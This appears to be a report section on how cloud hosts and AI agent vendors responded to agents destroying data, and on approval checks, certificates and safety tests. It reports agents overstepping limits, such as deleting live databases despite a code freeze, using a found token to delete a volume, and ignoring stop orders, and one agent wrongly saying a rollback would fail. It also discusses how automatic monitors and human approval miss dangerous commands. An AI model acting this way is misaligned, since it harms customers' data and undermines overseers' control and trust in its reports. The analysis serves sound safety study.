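| Protection | Optional or paid version | Included or on by default | Main source of pressure |
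|---|---|---|---|
| Block on public S3 buckets | 2018 | April 2023, for new buckets | Repeated leaks and press coverage |
| Stronger metadata service | November 2019 | In stages from March 2023, for new machines | The Capital One breach and the senators |
| Multi-factor login at Snowflake | Before the 2024 thefts | October 2024, for new accounts | Customers' losses and publicity |
| Detailed logs of Microsoft email | Before the 2023 intrusion | Promised in July 2023, delivered to federal agencies in February 2024 | The US government |

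The delays were much longer when measured from the time people knew about the problem. Public storage had been leaking data for about 13 years when AWS changed its default for all new buckets. About nine years passed between the first public discussion of the metadata service's weakness and the first safe default.

Snowflake and Microsoft acted within months of their breaches, possibly because their changes were less disruptive than those at AWS. Requiring AWS's new metadata service can break a customer's older programs, while Microsoft's free logs don't interfere with existing software. But compatibility can't explain the whole delay at AWS, because blocking public access to new storage buckets by default is also fairly easy to introduce, and customers who want a public bucket can turn the block off.

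Concentrated pressure is a more convincing explanation for how the providers responded. The storage leaks came one at a time, each from a different company that looked careless. At Snowflake, well-known companies lost data in the same way within a few weeks, so people asked what they had in common. Microsoft had angered a government that buys a great deal of its software. This is an informed guess from only four cases. If it is right, an agent vendor would face less pressure from a long series of separately deleted databases than from the same number of deletions in one week.

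The evidence on who forced the changes partly supports each prediction about agents. No court or regulator ordered any of these defaults, and the providers adopted them even though customers bore most of the direct losses. The providers' concern for their reputation and future sales was apparently enough to make them act, but it worked slowly, and usually only after many people had lost their privacy.

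### Which lessons apply to agents

Limits on access apply to AI agents almost unchanged. The Capital One intruder could read millions of records because the firewall had permission to read them. An agent whose credentials work only on a test database can't delete the live one, whether its mistake comes from a bad instruction, a confusing file name or a flaw in the model.

But least privilege is hard to make a default, because the right amount of access depends on the job. In 2024, years after the Capital One breach, 17.6% of EC2 machines still had excessive access to data, such as permission to read every storage bucket in the account. Datadog suggests this happens because teams loosen permissions after running into too many "access denied" errors. Teams will be tempted to do the same with agents, since an agent that keeps stopping to ask for access is less useful than one that can reach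 everything.

Reversible deletion may work even better for agents' mistakes than for cloud breaches, because nobody can recall data that strangers have copied, but a company can restore a deleted database if the host has kept a copy that the agent can't touch. After an agent's mistake, the cloud company Railway changed how deletion works for this reason. If storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, keeping a deleted one-terabyte database for another week costs about $6. A host could offer that to every customer without checking whether a person or an agent sent the command.

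Logging also carries over from cloud security to agents, provided it is turned on before anything goes wrong. In 2024, more than a quarter of the clusters on one popular AWS service for running applications had no audit logs. Datadog attributes this to the logs being off by default. Agent logs will help more with deleted tables than with false reports and invented records.

The comparison with cloud security doesn't hold for an agent's judgment. Whether a storage bucket is public has a definite answer, so a program can check a million of them in an afternoon. But an agent's decision to delete a table is right or wrong depending on what the user wanted, and the same command can be right one day and disastrous the next. A shop can cap the refunds its agent gives and confirm that the cap works, but it can't write a complete rule for which customers deserve a refund.

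Tests can measure an agent's judgment only on a sample of cases. If an agent handles 100 test refunds without an error, its true error rate could still be 3%, because an agent with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. At 10,000 refunds a month, that would mean 300 mistakes. A shop using the agent would also need to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model, whereas a private storage bucket stays private until someone changes its settings.

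Much of the damage may still be preventable without good judgment. Of the 72 harmful incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues verified, 44 (61%) involved wrong targets or unchecked drastic actions. Narrower access, confirmation steps and recoverable deletion could have prevented or softened many of them. The 61% is closer to an upper limit on the share these measures could address than an estimate of it, since some agents need access to live data to do their work, and people approve prompts without reading them.

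Datadog argues that AI is changing the speed and scale of cloud security but not its fundamentals. This is truer of the access agents have than of the decisions they make with it. It also means cloud companies could apply what they have already learned, but so far they have done so unevenly. Microsoft now blocks public access to new storage accounts by default, but it also creates long-lived keys by default for customers of Foundry, its service for running AI models. These keys work until someone replaces them, so a stolen one can be useful for years. As of September 2026, 97% of the organisations using Foundry had left that default in place.

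## What companies changed after their agents failed

Replit and Railway, a cloud hosting company, both announced repairs within days of agents destroying customers' data on their platforms. By comparison, cloud providers sometimes took years to make an optional protection standard. Amazon also tightened its rules after an outage involving its own agent, but it denied that AI was the cause.

### Replit and the shared database

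In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's coding agent in a 12-day experiment. He had ordered a code freeze, under which the agent should change nothing, but it deleted data from the live database. It also reported that a rollback would not work. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data manually.

The agent could reach live records because Replit used a single database for previews, tests and the published app, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains. The damage was limited because the app was only a demo, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

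Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause.

According to Tom's Hardware, Replit announced three main changes: separate databases for development and live use, a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them, and better backups. The database separation applied to new apps first, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

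Separating the development and live databases removes the condition that made the deletion possible. The models that Wang, Alam and colleagues tested never destroyed live data when that condition was absent. According to Replit's documentation as of December 2026, the agent cannot modify the live database, but it can read a copy and edit the development database.

Publishing an app still carries some risk, because Replit then applies structural changes, such as removed columns, to the live database. Replit flags changes that could delete data, offers a test on a copy and waits for the developer's approval. But if the developer renames a column and doesn't confirm the new name when asked, the column's data disappears. The separation also covers only databases that Replit manages, not outside ones that a developer connects to an app.

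Older apps took longer to fix. Under Replit's previous system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026, almost 11 months after Lemkin's data disappeared.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses itself. In December 2025 it was involved in an outage at AWS, which the Financial Times reported in February 2026 on the basis of four people familiar with the matter. Amazon disputed the report the next day. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, and Amazon published its own:

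| | Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A brief service interruption |
| Access | AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers, who did not need a second person's approval | Someone had misconfigured a role, which could happen with any tool or with manual work |
| Loss | A customer-facing system was down for 13 hours | One service, which helps customers track their AWS costs, was affected in one of 39 regions, and no customers enquired about it |
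| Blame | Staff let an agent work without intervention, and the result was "entirely foreseeable" | "User error", not AI |
| Second outage | Another incident involved a different tool, Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS was "entirely false" |

Amazon's account and the newspaper's conflict less than they seem to. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", which fits the newspaper's report that Kiro had an engineer's level of access. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon had also said that the second outage did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, which leaves open whether something smaller went wrong internally.

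Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. But the misconfigured role only made it possible for Kiro to delete the environment and doesn't explain why Kiro did so. If an agent is more likely than an engineer to delete an environment in order to repair it, giving the agent the same excess access is more dangerous. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures.

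After the outage, Amazon introduced "numerous safeguards" but named only staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. The Stack noted that Amazon did not define a peer or say whether the rule covers access by an agent. Kiro already asked its user for permission before acting by default, so the new rule adds a second person but does not remove the agent's ability to delete things. Amazon did not say whether it also narrowed the role's permissions, which would be a more dependable fix.

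Meanwhile, Amazon was encouraging its staff to use these tools more. The Financial Times reported that the company aimed to have 80% of its developers use AI for coding at least once a week. More AI-written changes mean more work for reviewers, so a review rule that works well at first may become less effective as developers use AI more.

The problem recurred in Amazon's retail business, which in March 2026 asked engineers to attend a meeting about a series of outages, including one that had taken down Amazon's website and shopping app for nearly six hours. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" involving, among other factors, "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to the note, safeguards for new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established". Amazon would now require a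 more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

The note did not list the incidents the group would discuss, and Amazon attributed the six-hour outage only to an erroneous software deployment, so we can't assume that AI caused it. Amazon called the meeting part of normal business. Still, the note describes the risk more candidly than Amazon's public statement on Kiro, which presented AI's involvement as incidental.

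Amazon's case is a useful test of the optimistic prediction because Amazon sold the agent, used it and ran the servers. It could not pass the loss to a separate vendor, user or hosting company, and it could repair any part of the system. It responded quickly, but the measures it disclosed depend mainly on people reviewing work carefully.

### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes what the agent did:

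1. It was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details.
2. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, which is the disk space that holds a database.
3. It searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file.
4. It used the token to send a delete command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume turned out to hold the live database.

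The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave full access to the account. The API, the interface programs use to send Railway commands, carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. The ordinary backups seemed to disappear too, and the latest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

PocketOS and its customers bore most of the loss. On Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data from its disaster backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in contact, but the disruption had already lasted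 about 30 hours.

Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its own rules and Railway for making the deletion so easy, and contacted lawyers. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. Cooper acknowledged that the command had reached an old part of the API that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. Several days later, Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

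### What Railway repaired

Railway (2025) announced a way to restore deleted volumes eight months before the PocketOS incident. When the incident happened, Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API still deleted volumes immediately. Amazon's early default for storage buckets made the same distinction between people and programs.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that the 48-hour delay on deleting volumes now covers deletions made through the API. Railway keeps the data during the delay so the customer can cancel. It also delays deleting the backups. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the old command had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

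Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself. But many companies use automated scripts to delete volumes, and those scripts would stop working if Railway required a person to confirm each command. With a delay, the scripts still run, and nobody has to judge correctly in advance whether a deletion is a mistake.

But the delay only helps if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, that window closes at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. PocketOS would have met the deadline, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a company that lost a rarely used archive might not. Replit gives customers seven days to recover a live database they have removed. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't help if an agent logs in to a database and empties its tables, because that doesn't delete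 the volume.

Railway's other safeguards were less relevant than they sounded. After the incident, Cooper promoted a product called Guardrails, but Abdelwahab describes only two policies available at the time, both covering connections to the public internet, not deletion. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own agent and its official connection for outside agents, which have narrower sets of tools. These may well be safer, but the agent at PocketOS bypassed them by using a token it found on the computer. The API fix protects customers however an agent connects.

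### Whether Railway narrowed its tokens

Crane's complaint that every token gave full access was too strong. Even before the incident, a Railway token could cover the whole account, one workspace, or one environment within a project, such as the test version of an app. Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and promises only to "take another look" at it.

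There is no public sign that Railway has limited what its tokens can do since then. In early December 2026, Railway's *Public API* listed the same token types and explained more clearly what each one covers. An account token could still do anything its owner could, and users could not create a token that, for example, manages web addresses but cannot delete data.

That missing option matters because even the narrowest token might not have protected PocketOS's database. If Crane needed the token to manage the live service's web addresses, the token would have needed access to the live environment, where it could also have deleted the database. In September 2026 a user confirmed that such tokens could still do this. 0xsikipon, in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, complains that they can delete a volume but not rename it. Anyone whose program has to rename a volume therefore needs a broader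 token, even if they would rather limit the program's access.

In August, Railway improved access controls for people by introducing groups that limit which projects an employee can see (*Changelog #0303*, 2026). Only large customers on certain plans can use the groups, and administrators have to switch them on. The groups could limit the damage from an employee's mistake, but they do not add a token that cannot delete data.

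Railway made mistakes easier to reverse but left the underlying access almost unchanged. Delaying deletion takes little work and requires nothing from customers, whereas narrower permissions require Railway to distinguish many kinds of command and customers to choose among them. The delay is probably the better first fix, but it doesn't stop an agent with a stolen or forgotten token from reading data or changing settings.

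### Automatic checks at Cursor and Anthropic

A later change at Cursor went in a different direction. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a setting that lets agents work longer with fewer requests for approval. Cursor runs each command through these checks:

1. If the user has put the command on a list of permitted ones, it runs immediately.
2. If the command can run in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network, Cursor runs it there.
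3. Otherwise, another AI model decides whether to allow the command, try a different approach or ask the user.

Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) shows that this mode was the default by late June. It might have stopped the PocketOS deletion, either by blocking the agent's connection to Railway or by recognising the command as dangerous. But Cursor warns that the AI check makes mistakes and calls the mode a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

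That warning was borne out over the summer, when a user reported in a Cursor forum post, *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, that the agent had permanently deleted most of the files on their desktop while trying to remove one leftover folder. The user had Auto-review on, and the agent ran the command without requesting approval. The user had backups but later had to reinstall Windows, and put the true loss at about 178 gigabytes.

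Cursor's staff recommended stricter settings, a custom rule to block dangerous commands, and backups on a separate drive. This advice is sensible but protects only the people who follow it. In *Critical incident*, an earlier forum thread about similar damage, staff called the problem a "known issue". They said Cursor's protection for files outside a project did not cover commands such as deletions, and they would not give a date for a change.

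Anthropic made a similar change to its coding agent, Claude Code, in August. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an automatic check that blocks actions likely to be destructive or irreversible. In a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, the check blocked 937, or 89%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check and 6.3% of those where users approved actions themselves. The difference is encouraging but may not be due to the check, because users chose their own mode and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The figures also do not show how common harm is in unflagged sessions.

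These automatic checks protect people who never change a setting, but they only lower the odds of a disaster. In real use, the 116 commands that got through Anthropic's check would have run, so Anthropic recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

### Which changes pass the test

The same three criteria that separate a real repair of the shoe shop's refund agent from a superficial one can be applied to these changes:

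| Change | Fewer or smaller failures? | Works without vigilance? | Protects customers who did not ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit stops its agent from changing live databases | Yes | Yes, for databases Replit manages | Yes |
| Replit improves backups and rollback | Smaller | Mostly, but someone has to notice the loss | Yes |
| Replit adds a planning-only mode | Yes, while a user has it on | No | No |
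| Replit refunds Lemkin | No | Does not apply | No |
| Amazon requires peer review for production access | Probably fewer | No | Yes |
| Amazon trains its staff | Perhaps slightly fewer | No | Yes, but weakly |
| Amazon's retail business requires senior approval of some AI-assisted changes | Probably fewer | No | Yes |
| Railway delays API deletions and the deletion of backups | Smaller | Mostly, but someone has to notice within 48 hours | Yes |
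| Railway explains its token types more clearly | Only if users choose narrower tokens | No | No |
| Railway introduces access groups for employees | Probably smaller | Yes, once an administrator turns them on | No |
| Cursor makes Auto-review the default | Unclear | Partly | Yes |
| Anthropic makes its automatic check the default | Probably fewer | Mostly | Yes, on most plans |

Replit's separate databases and Railway's delayed deletion are the strongest of these changes. Both companies host the data, so they can enforce a rule no matter what the agent does. Cursor and Anthropic have a harder task, because their software has to detect whether a command is a mistake. The host is often the company that can most easily prevent a mistaken deletion, even when the error begins with the model.

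Amazon hosts its own systems but did not announce a comparable fix. Its customers benefit from peer review without having to ask for it, but only if Amazon's engineers keep taking the reviews seriously, because a second approver can fail in the same ways as the first.

Publicity may help explain who got a repair. Lemkin had a large following, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Both soon heard from a chief executive, while users on Cursor's forum received a list of settings to change. But publicity alone wasn't enough to get a repair, since Crane's post also sharply criticised Cursor. Crane considered Railway's failures arguably worse, and Railway had an obvious fault in its own product and could copy a ready-made fix from its website.

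### Similar deletions later in 2026

Such incidents continued elsewhere after the repairs at Replit and Railway. Antipov (2026) describes one from July in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database. To compare two versions of the database's structure, the agent used a tool that needs a temporary database it can erase. The agent gave it the live one, and the tool wiped all 22 tables. The website was a personal project, and the developer restored much of the data from backups and other sources.

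In September a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained links to live files. It treated the links as ordinary folders and deleted the files they pointed to. The incident also damaged the project's version history, and commenters criticised the lack of a remote backup. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a Reddit post that its author later deleted, so the evidence is weak.

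The October case, in which an AI agent reportedly deleted a season of a Swedish television show, may not belong on the list, because the broadcaster blamed human error. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says the backup system also failed and the producers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. The broadcaster's phrase, "the human factor", could mean that a person deleted the files. It could also mean that a person gave an agent too much access, which is how Amazon described its own outage.

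The July case looks very much like Lemkin's, because an agent could again reach live data during work that needed only a disposable copy. But three reports cannot establish a trend or show that the industry isn't learning. If companies give agents many more tasks, deletions can increase even as each task becomes safer. Journalists have also learned to look for these stories, so later cases may be easier to find.

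These incidents happened on another company's database service, a developer's own computer and a production company's server, where Replit's and Railway's protections did not apply, so they don't show that the repairs failed either. They suggest that one company can learn a lesson thoroughly without the next company learning it. To measure progress, we would need the number of deletions per million tasks in which an agent had access to live data, and ideally the share of those deletions that customers could reverse.

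### Customers who stayed and companies that pulled back

A company can also respond to a failure by withdrawing the agent or giving it less to do. Withdrawal prevents further failures by that agent, and the threat of it gives vendors a reason to improve. Yet the two best-known victims did not give up on AI. A few days after the deletion, Crane told Leib that it would be "stupid" not to use AI every day. Lemkin's site, SaaStr, judged that Replit's new release addressed most of the problems the site had run into, but still questioned whether such tools were ready for commercial apps.

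The forum user who lost a Documents folder called Cursor unusable, but the one who had to reinstall Windows said the problem did not stop them from using it. These sources don't include people who leave without complaining, so they probably overstate customer loyalty.

Among large companies, partial retreats are easier to find than complete ones. Amazon restricted how some of its engineers could use AI but kept its tools. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant for routine requests. Klarna disclosed no loss from a particular failure, so its retreat looks more like dissatisfaction with quality than a response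 to an accident.

There is no reliable count of withdrawals caused by losses. The most widely quoted figure is Gartner's June 2025 forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Gartner cited rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls, and only the last is directly about failures. Even if the forecast proves accurate, many of those projects will have ended because they were not useful enough, rather than because they did damage.

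It can make sense for a company to keep using an agent after a serious loss. If an agent saves a company $10,000 a month but has a 1% chance each month of causing a $200,000 loss, the expected loss is $2,000 a month, so the company is still $8,000 a month better off on average. A rival agent that saved as much but failed half as often would be worth another $1,000 a month, but the company might not switch if moving its work were expensive or if it could not tell which agent was safer.

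Distrust doesn't necessarily make people careful. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource sells a tool for checking code. A ban may also miss much of an organisation's agent use, since the Cloud Security Alliance found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about.

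So far, the risk to vendors that customers will stop using agents altogether seems fairly low. A customer is more likely to keep the agent and reduce its access, as Lemkin could do once Replit separated its databases. The vendor then keeps the sale, and the reduced access can prevent another deletion as well as dropping the agent would.

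## Controls that satisfy a checklist but prevent little

A company that wants to reassure customers about its agent needs evidence it can show them. Suppose the vendor of an agent that pays invoices has $60,000 to spend. An outside security audit would produce a report that every customer can see. The same money could halve the agent's wrong payments, from four in every 1,000 invoices to two, but customers would struggle to notice. If a buyer tried the old and new versions on 1,000 invoices each, there is about a 27% chance that the new version would make at least as many wrong payments as the old one. With 10,000 invoices each, that chance falls below 1%, but few buyers will run such a long trial.

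So the audit will probably win more sales. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026) describes billboards that Scytale, a compliance company, put up during New York's tech week. They warned start-ups that a potential customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report (an auditor's opinion on how a company protects customers' data) and that they didn't have one. Scytale sells help with getting these reports, so its claim that AI start-ups lose deals without them is advertising, but it chose a worry it expected founders to recognise.

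Visible controls can prevent failures too. How much they prevent depends on details that the customer usually doesn't see.

### People who approve almost everything

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% and argues that such approval is not a meaningful safeguard.

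A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if only 1% of commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 provides better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

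Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The shoe shop's employee has more than 300 refunds to approve each day and would reach the 50th before mid-morning.

Anthropic's automatic check, tested on the same commands, blocked 937 of them, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had missed, so adding a typical human reviewer to it would have raised the number of blocked commands only to 943.

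Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with its automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had none of their own data at stake, and a developer whose live database is at risk may read the requests more carefully. But low stakes alone don't explain why refusals fell as the requests accumulated. Users also began a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with the requests switched off.

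### The overseer who takes the blame

An approval step that prevents almost nothing can still be useful to a company, because it provides a person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over the system, and this protects the technology. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected.

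*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who oversaw an agent in name only. She let it sort her email and told it to suggest deletions but not to act until she agreed. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued until she shut down the program by hand.

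Users can also approve every step without approving the result. Suppose an agent asks to copy a customer table and then asks to delete the original. Both requests look sensible, but if the copy failed, the deletion destroys the data. Huang imagines a record of 47 approvals that doesn't show their combined effect. In a dispute, that record would still show that the user had agreed to every step. Huang adds that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't specify whether people should judge single operations or the overall outcome.

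Blaming the overseer is sometimes fair. Someone who approves a clearly labelled request to delete a live database bears some responsibility for the loss. It is harder to blame a reviewer who had three seconds to decide and couldn't see the database or stop the agent.

### Keeping approval for the decisions that matter

Defenders of human approval can reply that companies ask for it too often, and the Anthropic data give this some support. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single commands. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. But it suggests that people who approve commands without reading them still read plans.

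Reserving approval for important actions also gives the reviewer enough time to check each one. If the shop's employee needs three minutes to check a refund properly, checking all 10,000 would take 500 hours a month, while checking only the 20 largest would take one hour.

Staufer and colleagues found four browser agents that already ask for approval only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automatic check for all his own coding but checks each review himself when the agent reviews colleagues' code for him.

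Asking for approval less often is probably not enough, because about 83% of the testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session. The request also has to stand out from routine ones and show what the reviewer needs to know, such as the name of the live database and whether a backup exists. Anthropic's experiment didn't test a request like that, so the case for rare approvals is plausible but unproven. Rare approvals also can't catch harm that builds up through many small steps, such as a series of refunds, which a cap on the total would handle better than a person.

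### What certificates cover

Compliance certificates are much more common among agent vendors than published safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found documented compliance standards for 25 of the 30 agents in their index, but safety frameworks for only 20. They also observed that vendors of platforms for building business agents define safety mainly in terms of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, lists certifications for Breeze and had a security firm try to break in, but gives no details of the methods or results.

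The shoe shop may learn very little from even an honest certificate of this kind. An auditor can confirm that a vendor encrypts its data and removes former employees' accounts without asking how often the agent pays a refund twice.

Hospitals offer some evidence on whether security measures work when organisations adopt them mainly for appearance. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) compares this "symbolic" adoption to a house with an alarm sticker and no alarm, and contrasts it with "substantive" adoption, where the measures are part of everyday work. The study covered more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches from 2005 to 2013, and measured security investment by counting technologies such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection.

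Angst and colleagues could not observe how seriously each hospital used its technology, so they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. Hospitals in the group they called symbolic tended to be smaller, older and for-profit. They had expected teaching hospitals to be in this group too, but those were more likely to be in the other group, the substantive adopters.

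In the symbolic group, hospitals with more security technologies had a growing risk of a breach. In the substantive group, the risk levelled off after about a year but did not fall. By 2013, the estimated gap in risk between the groups was about 38 percentage points.

The model used breaches to define the groups, so a group with a rising risk of breaches will naturally look worse at preventing them. Only about 2% of hospitals had a breach in 2013, so if the model is right, the symbolic group can have included only about one hospital in 20. Those hospitals may have had other problems that the study didn't measure. Hospitals with more security tools may also detect more breaches. The study is therefore better evidence that buying security products doesn't guarantee security than that symbolic adoption causes breaches. Security Magazine quotes Angst's advice that new technology needs training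 and new procedures, and that the benefits take time.

The reason for an investment may also matter. In *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson describes a study with Juhee Kwon of 2,386 American hospitals over five years. Investments made before a breach were associated with lower failure rates than those made in response to one, and were more cost-effective. Kwon and Johnson also found that outside pressure weakened the benefit of early investment. Hospitals that invest early may simply be better run, which would explain part of the difference. Still, the findings weaken the hope that failures and customers' demands will make agent vendors careful, because both lead to the kinds of investment that seemed to work less well.

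A later study looked at something closer to a certificate. American hospitals could attest that they met a federal standard for using electronic health records, which included protecting the data. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that didn't, and compared how their breaches changed:

| Type of breach | Short term | Later |
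|---|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Accidental, by insiders | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by insiders | No link found | No link found |

The attestation seems to have had some benefits, but they varied with the type of breach and the time since the hospital attested. A customer who knew only that a hospital had attested could not have told which breaches had become less likely. There seems to be no comparable study of standards for AI agents, including standards linked to insurance.

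### The allegations against Delve

A certificate is misleading if nobody did the checking. In March 2026 Delve, a start-up that sells software to automate compliance, was accused of supplying such certificates. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a group of anonymous former customers examined 494 SOC 2 reports and alleged that 493 were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. The group also alleged that draft reports came with the auditor's conclusions already written. In DeepDelver's *Delve*, the group claims that some clients' public "trust pages" listed security measures they had never put in place.

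Delve denies the accusations. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports the company's response that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the allegedly fabricated evidence consisted of standard templates. Templates could explain why reports share whole paragraphs, but they would not explain why, as the group alleges, someone wrote conclusions before the auditor had tested anything.

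These allegations are unproven and don't show how common false certificates are, but the incentives behind them are easy to understand. The company seeking the certificate usually pays for the audit and wants it to be quick and cheap. If its customers ask only whether a report exists, hiring a careful auditor costs the company more without winning it extra sales. This is another example of the lemons problem. IANS Research warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be left with the legal liability.

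### Tests that look only for attacks

Safety tests seem more promising because they measure what an agent does, but even a rigorous test can miss the failures that cost businesses the most.

InjecAgent, a well-known benchmark, tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email or a web page. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 17 tools that a user might give an agent with each of 62 attacks. Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with the incidents in their registry. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, but 92 of the failures in the registry did not. The cases also cover only three of the registry's 12 types of system: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

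An agent could therefore pass all 1,054 cases and still delete the wrong database during routine maintenance. InjecAgent was designed to test attacks, which do real harm, so this gap is not a flaw in the benchmark. It becomes a problem if a vendor presents a good score as evidence that its agent is safe in general. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent security, but their point about the cases is easy to verify.

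Other tests have similar gaps. Kumar and colleagues note that AgentDojo's 629 security cases are also artificial attacks, while AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. Al Hasan and Biswas point out that ordinary coding benchmarks check whether the code works, not whether the agent changed something it should have left alone. An agent could score highly on both kinds of test and still break a live system.

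To cover failures that involve no attacker, testers would have to give agents ordinary tasks in difficult conditions. The agent might have more access than it needs, find that a file is missing, or have to recover from a command that only partly worked. The test would check the state of the whole system as well as the agent's answer. Such a test is harder to build than a list of attacks, because the tester has to decide what the agent should have left alone.

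### What developers disclose about their tests

Buyers can't judge the quality of a test if the developer doesn't publish it. In the latest AI Agent Index, which covers public information up to the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Developers did publish scores on capability tests for nine agents, so some were willing to publish results that helped sell the product.

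Some safety evaluations cover only the underlying AI model, which lacks the agent's tools and permissions. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes one researcher who complains that many developers "tick the AI safety box" this way. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 agents operating with the highest levels of autonomy had published safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

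Companies publish the least safety information about agents for businesses. Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 66% of the safety items they looked for in these agents, compared with 44% for chat products. They call the overall pattern a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general principles but only selected evidence.

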